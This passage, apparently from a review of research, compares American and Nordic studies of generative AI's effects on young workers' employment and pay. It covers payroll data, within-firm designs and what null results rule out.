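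### From code to jobs

Commits and pushes can rise for reasons that have little to do with productivity. Developers may split the same day's work into one commit or ten. They may also move time to coding from other tasks. *AI and jobs* reports that open-source maintainers in a study of Copilot, described in GitHub's *Inside the research*, shifted from project management towards coding. A programmer who loses a job may push more code to impress employers or because they have more free time.

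A true rise in productivity still would not settle what happens to employment. If output per developer rises by a share $a$ and the amount of software that customers buy rises by a share $d$, employment changes by

$$\frac{1+d}{1+a} - 1$$

With $a$ at 30 percent, employment falls by 15 percent if demand rises by 10 percent, and grows by 15 percent if demand rises by 50 percent. At best, the GitHub studies provide evidence only on $a$. They cannot explain the fall in employment among young developers, and they provide no evidence on pay, since many open-source contributors are volunteers.

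Comparing by access is the part of this approach that also applies to employment. A study could use payroll records instead of commits to compare developers at firms that ban AI tools with developers at firms that allow them. It would still have to account for spillovers, because firms with AI may win customers from firms without it.

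## Why do studies with other designs sometimes find losses?

The American and Finnish SDID studies pool workers of all ages, and neither found a clear change in jobs. Several studies that look separately at the youngest workers find losses, and the best known of these uses American payroll records.

### American payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They rank occupations by their Eloundou scores and divide them into fifths. After November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall in exposed occupations is therefore

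$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 19\%$$

The same calculation gave 15 percent with data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

The 19 percent comes from totals that are not adjusted for other differences between occupations. The researchers also ran regressions on occupations, using firms they could follow from January 2018. The table shows the change in employment in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed, in percentage points. Each of the last three columns adjusts for one characteristic of occupations.

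| Age | No adjustment | Sensitivity to interest rates | Remote work | Share of graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −15.2 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −6.2 | −6.6 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2.9 |

Only the first three estimates for the youngest group are significant at the 5 percent level. Adjusting for education halves the loss, but it isn't clear that researchers should adjust for it. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes a real effect of AI, whereas it corrects a bias if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. Even in occupations with few graduates, young people in the most exposed jobs had losses, so education cannot be the whole explanation.

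The trends were not parallel before ChatGPT either. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall undid the pandemic boom and brought the gap back near its old level by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards. A return to normal can't explain those 17 points, but whatever ended the boom could also have pushed relative employment below its old level.

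The kind of AI use matters too. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues entered three measures of Claude use in one regression, automation one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10 percent fall in young people's employment. Neither augmentation nor total use was significantly associated with a change. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

The payroll sample may exaggerate the national loss. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was −13.2 percent in the ADP data but only −2.2 percent in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a 95 percent interval from −5.5 to +1.1. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at −23 percent in the ADP data and −21 percent in the survey. The difference arises in education, health and public administration, where the survey has young people's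 employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Changes to the survey's population weights explain some of the difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs with employers outside the ADP sample.

The researchers call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They think AI probably contributed but do not say how much of the 19 percent it caused.

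### Sweden's seven months

The Swedish central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, use this interval to separate the two. They counted 4.6 million job advertisements by occupation and month, from January 2020 to February 2026, and estimated

$$\ln(\text{ads}_{it}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta_1\,(\text{after April 2022})_t \times \text{High}_i + \beta_2\,(\text{after ChatGPT})_t \times \text{High}_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

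where $\text{High}_i$ equals 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations. If higher rates caused the relative fall in advertising, it should begin in April and $\beta_1$ should be negative. If AI caused it, the fall should come later and show up in $\beta_2$. The estimates are −0.127 for $\beta_1$ and −0.062 for $\beta_2$, and only $\beta_1$ is statistically significant. Advertisements for exposed occupations thus fell by about 12 percent relative to others after the first rate rise, and by perhaps another 6 percent after ChatGPT.

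The test is clever but not decisive, because it treats each event as a single step, whereas interest rates kept rising after November and usually take months to affect hiring. $\beta_2$ could therefore include some of the effect of higher rates. The result also depends on the exposure score. More of the decline falls in the ChatGPT period with the Eloundou scores than with a Swedish index.

Lodefalk and colleagues studied employment using monthly register data on everyone employed in Sweden, and compared exposed with less exposed occupations inside the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent among 22- to 25-year-olds and by 4.9 percent among those aged 26 to 30, relative to other occupations. It had risen by 1.3 percent among people over 50.

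Trends before the release differed in every age group, but exposed employment had been gaining in the two youngest groups, so extending the old trend would make their loss larger. With a false start date of July 2022, the estimates stay flat through 2023 and drop sharply only in 2024 and 2025. This is late for an effect of the first rate rise, but also well after ChatGPT's release. Swedish employment law may explain part of the age pattern, since employers who cut staff generally have to protect the longest-serving workers.

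### Lower American pay and fewer job moves

American evidence on pay conflicts with the SDID estimate of an $89 weekly gain. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th in information, finance, professional services and other knowledge-intensive industries. In a government survey of employers, median real hourly pay in the more exposed occupations had fallen 4.9 percent relative to the less exposed ones by 2025, with no detectable change in employment. In data from Revelio, a company that compiles online profiles and job advertisements, advertised pay had fallen 8.7 percent and starting pay 10.8 percent by 2026.

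The two results may not describe the same jobs, because Chen and colleagues covered all industries. The conflict could also come from the new cap on recorded earnings, which inflated the averages in the SDID study but not the medians in the employer survey.

The evidence for wage losses also has problems. The less exposed occupations in these industries include cleaners and security guards at contracting firms. If a shortage of such workers raised their pay after the pandemic, more exposed occupations would appear to lose wages even without AI. Azar and colleagues allow each industry its own yearly changes, but this does not account for differences between occupations in the same industry. Revelio also estimates many of the starting wages from job titles, locations and other sources.

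Other records show smaller or opposite changes in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries, which exclude bonuses and shares. In Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl found that among people over 30, monthly earnings in the most exposed jobs rose by 1 to 2 percent relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firm. Relative earnings did not change for younger people.

In the American data, the yearly rate at which people in exposed occupations left their employer also fell by 3.0 percentage points relative to others, or about a fifth. Almost all of this was a fall in moves straight from one job to another, and moves out of work did not change significantly. Azar and colleagues conclude that exposed workers have fewer alternatives, which lets employers pay them less. In a labour market like this, workers can become worse off without any rise in unemployment, which is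 the outcome used in the American SDID study.

### Norway, Denmark and Finland

The Norwegian data show both a loss and a null result, depending on which occupations one compares. Hernæs and Kostøl found that employment of software developers aged 21 to 30 fell by about 18 percent relative to population, while employment of young electricians did not fall. But these two occupations were hand-picked. When the researchers ranked all occupations by exposure, employment of 21- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed fifth had grown by about 2 percent relative to the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of about 2.

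They then repeated the American payroll design for ages 22 to 25. Over the whole period after ChatGPT, exposed occupations fell behind by an average of only 3 log points, or about 3 percent. But the gap opened in spring 2025 and reached 35 log points, or about 30 percent, by February 2026. That is larger than the American gap, but it comes from ten months of data from a subset of mostly larger firms. The confidence intervals are wide, and the groups were not moving in parallel beforehand.

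The Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could see who actually used the technology. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The latest round, in late 2024, has answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, which they linked to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They used DiD to compare workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not. The confidence intervals rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction, even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

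Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, much as it did in America. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that employers replaced beginners with chatbots.

Danish adopters were, however, more likely to have switched occupations, often into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but there were too few of them to affect average earnings. The chatbots may not have caused this gain, since people who change jobs voluntarily usually do so for better pay.

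In Finland, Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the main American analyses on records of the whole population and found no systematic losses linked to exposure among the young. They attribute a modest decline in young people's employment to demographic change. Demographic change can explain the decline without AI only because employment fell in exposed and unexposed occupations together, as it would with a smaller generation. Lodefalk and colleagues note that the Finnish result also holds in a within-employer comparison like theirs, so the use of that comparison cannot explain why Sweden differs.

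### Averaging over ages and months

An estimate for all workers can be close to zero even if young people lose many jobs. If young workers make up a share $s$ of an occupation, and employment changes by $\Delta_Y$ among the young and $\Delta_O$ among everyone else, the total changes by

$$\Delta = s\,\Delta_Y + (1-s)\,\Delta_O$$

People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American payroll sample. If they are 8 percent of an occupation and their employment falls by 19 percent while everyone else's stays the same, total employment falls by 1.5 percent. The Finnish SDID study could reliably detect only falls of about 4.6 percent or more, so it would probably have missed this one. If employment among the other 92 percent grew by 1.7 percent, total employment would not fall.

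Pay can hide opposite movements in the same way. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) used data from 2018 to June 2026 from the same American household survey as the SDID study to estimate how much more people earn for each extra year of schooling or experience. In exposed occupations, the premium for a year of schooling fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to other occupations, from about 7.5 percent. The pay advantage of someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague therefore shrank by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 30. An extra year of experience became worth more to people early in their careers and less to those with 25 years of experience. The results hardly changed when a single cap was applied to earnings throughout, so the new recording rule does not explain them.

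SDID's headline estimate is an average over months, which also hides changes over time. In Sweden, the average loss for 22- to 25-year-olds over the whole period after ChatGPT's release was 1.0 percent, but the loss had reached 5.5 percent by the end. In Norway, the average was 3 percent and the final gap was 30 percent.

The studies stop at different times and compare different groups, which makes some of their disagreement only apparent.

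| Country | End of data | Comparison | Youngest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | December 2024 | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that do not | No difference |
| Sweden | June 2025 | Exposed and other jobs at the same employer | −5.5% at the end |
| Finland | September 2025 | More and less exposed jobs | No systematic loss |
| Norway | February 2026 | Most and least exposed fifths at the same firm | About −30% at the end |
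| United States | June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths and the other three | −19% at the end |

The Danish data end before the Norwegian gap opened. If the Norwegian study had also ended in December 2024, it would have found no gap among 22- to 25-year-olds. Timing cannot explain why the Finnish and Swedish results differ, because the Swedish data ended earlier than the Finnish data but already showed a loss.

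Looking at narrow age groups and final months can mislead, because some group will look bad in some month by chance. The American researchers chose the band from 22 to 25, and the others adopted it before seeing their own countries' results. That makes the Swedish result more convincing than if the Swedish researchers had searched for the worst-hit ages themselves. It adds less support to the Norwegian result for the last few months, where the estimates are so noisy.

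### Firm shocks and occupational trends

The Swedish study, and one version each of the Norwegian and American analyses, compare jobs within the same firm in the same month. For young workers in exposure group $q$ at firm $f$ in month $t$, the model is

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\text{employment}_{fqt}] = \alpha_{fq} + \beta_{ft} + \gamma_{qt}$$

The constant $\alpha_{fq}$ accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs. The firm-by-month effect $\beta_{ft}$ removes any equal percentage change across all of the firm's young employment in that month. The estimate, $\gamma_{qt}$, is the remaining change in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones. The next table applies this to four invented cases.

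| What happens | True effect of AI on exposed jobs | Within-firm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A firm loses orders and employs 10% fewer young people in every job | 0 | 0 |
| Remote work leads every firm to employ 10% fewer young people in exposed jobs | 0 | −10% |
| AI leads every firm to employ 10% fewer young people in exposed jobs | −10% | −10% |
| A rival with better AI takes a firm's customers, and the firm employs 10% fewer young people in every job | −10% | 0 |

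The method leaves out both the lost orders and the rival's gain, but it wrongly attributes the effect of remote work to AI, because that effect differs between occupations. A study of occupations with SDID has roughly the opposite strengths. Its unit weights can balance an occupational trend that was visible before the release, but it cannot distinguish a fall in an occupation's employment caused by the work itself from one caused by trouble at the firms that employ those people.

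In Norway, comparing jobs within firms instead of comparing occupations made little difference for workers aged 21 to 30. Using the same firms, Hernæs and Kostøl estimated +1.3 percent within firms and +1.0 percent across occupations. The American within-firm estimates were less stable. They were the main result in earlier versions of the payroll study, at 16 percent with data to September 2025. After the data were improved, these estimates changed more than the raw gap did, and they are no longer the main result in the latest version.

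The Danish design removes occupational trends because it compares people and workplaces within the same occupations. It would also remove an effect of AI that reached every workplace. Even where employers did nothing to encourage chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one, and encouragement almost doubled that share. If young people's losses were proportional to use, the comparison would recover only about half of the loss at the encouraging workplaces. Employers might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet. That would lower employment at both groups of workplaces, so the Danish study would not detect it.

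### Hiring changes before total employment

The American gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers left exposed jobs no more often than before. A fall in hiring affects total employment slowly, since it takes years for the people already there to leave. If hiring drops permanently by a share $c$, and a constant share of workers leaves at a yearly rate $\delta$, then employment after $t$ years has fallen by

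$$c\,\big(1 - e^{-\delta t}\big)$$

Suppose hiring of young people drops by a quarter and 40 percent of them leave the group each year, including those who turn 26. Their employment is 8 percent lower after one year and 17 percent lower after three. If they make up 8 percent of the occupation, total employment is down by only 1.4 percent after three years. Because the loss is gradual, an event study would show no sudden drop in employment at ChatGPT's release, even if hiring had dropped that day.

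A hiring slump for any reason would hit young people hardest, because they are the ones looking for first jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* tests this on earlier recessions. It uses records of American employment by industry and state to compare young workers in exposed industries with young workers elsewhere, then subtracts the corresponding difference for people aged 35 to 44.

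The recent relative loss, measured at the end of 2025, was 0.178 in logs, or about 16 percent. The losses after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI, were similar, at 0.168 and 0.193. In those recessions, however, exposed industries also cut older workers. This time older workers' employment held up, which is consistent with AI replacing beginners more easily than experienced staff, but also with an ordinary hiring freeze without layoffs.

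### What a null result rules out

A null result can be consistent with all the job losses that AI might plausibly have caused so far. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* uses as its benchmark the case where employers cut employment by the full number of hours that AI saves. American workers report using AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent. On the relevant survey dates, they saved about 0.36 hours for each hour of use. In the paper's model, employment falls by $q$ for each unit of AI's share of hours, so the benchmark is $q = 0.36$.

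The paper uses household survey data to early 2026 to re-estimate a comparison designed by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale. Employment in exposed occupations rose by 1.3 percent relative to others, with a 95 percent interval from −5.0 to +7.6 percent. The lower end corresponds to $q = 0.39$. If all the saved time had turned into job losses, employment in exposed occupations would have fallen by about 4.6 percent relative to others, which is just inside the interval. A similar comparison by another researcher gives a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

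The margin is so thin that the result depends on how it is calculated. An earlier run of one variant, with 499 random resamples of the data, seemed to rule out the benchmark, but a run with almost two million resamples did not.

The Budget Lab also publishes an SDID estimate for exposed occupations' average share of employment. Its interval converts to about the same limit, 0.39, though the conversion is rough because the paper could not reconstruct the original weights. So a null SDID result for workers of all ages is no more reassuring than the other null results.

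If the model's assumptions hold, these results rule out larger losses. If employment fell one for one with the hours in which people use AI, so that $q = 1$, the gap would have exceeded 10 percent. But a 19 percent loss among the young lowers an occupation's total employment by 1.5 percent, which is well within the interval, so the American payroll result does not contradict the American null results.

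Norway's null result for ages 21 to 30 is more informative, if one accepts parallel trends. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 made up a third of that group, and their employment loss grew steadily from zero to 19 percent. That loss would have lowered the whole group's employment by an average of about 3 percent over the period. The Norwegian interval excludes losses above about 2 percent, so the study should have detected a decline as large as the American one. Once Hernæs and Kostøl allow trends to differ as much as they did before ChatGPT, the interval becomes far too wide to exclude such a decline.

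### What SDID by age group would add

Facius and Iacono's SDID estimates for young Norwegians were small and not significant, and backdating produced false effects of similar or larger size. Nobody has published the same analysis for the American payroll data, where the loss is clearest. Those data begin in January 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT, and cover about 600 occupations that employ young people.

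SDID would weight the less exposed occupations so that young people's employment in them had followed the same path as in the more exposed ones, including the boom of 2020 and the decline that followed. If employment in the weighted occupations also fell below its old level after 2022, the estimated effect would shrink, and the end of the boom would be a better explanation than AI. If it levelled off instead, the case for AI would be stronger. If no weighted average could reproduce the boom, that would show that the 19 percent figure lacks a good comparison group.

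A researcher could also use older workers in the same occupation. For occupation $i$ in month $t$, the outcome would be

$$R_{it} = \log(\text{young employment}_{it}) - \log(\text{older employment}_{it})$$

Suppose a slump in the technology industry cuts the employment of software developers by 10 percent at every age, and AI cuts young developers' employment by a further 8 percent. The slump cancels out of $R_{it}$, leaving the 8 percent loss. SDID would then have to balance only the shocks that affect young and older developers differently, such as remote work or a hiring freeze. The estimate would measure the loss among young developers relative to older ones, so it would miss any loss that AI caused equally in both groups.

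Small numbers are the main obstacle. In an occupation with 20 young workers, one departure changes the outcome by 5 percent, and if an occupation has no young workers, the logarithm is undefined. Dropping small occupations or combining similar ones would reduce the noise but leave fewer controls to weight. Results would also need to be reported by quarter, because the Swedish and Norwegian losses came so late that they barely showed up in a single average.
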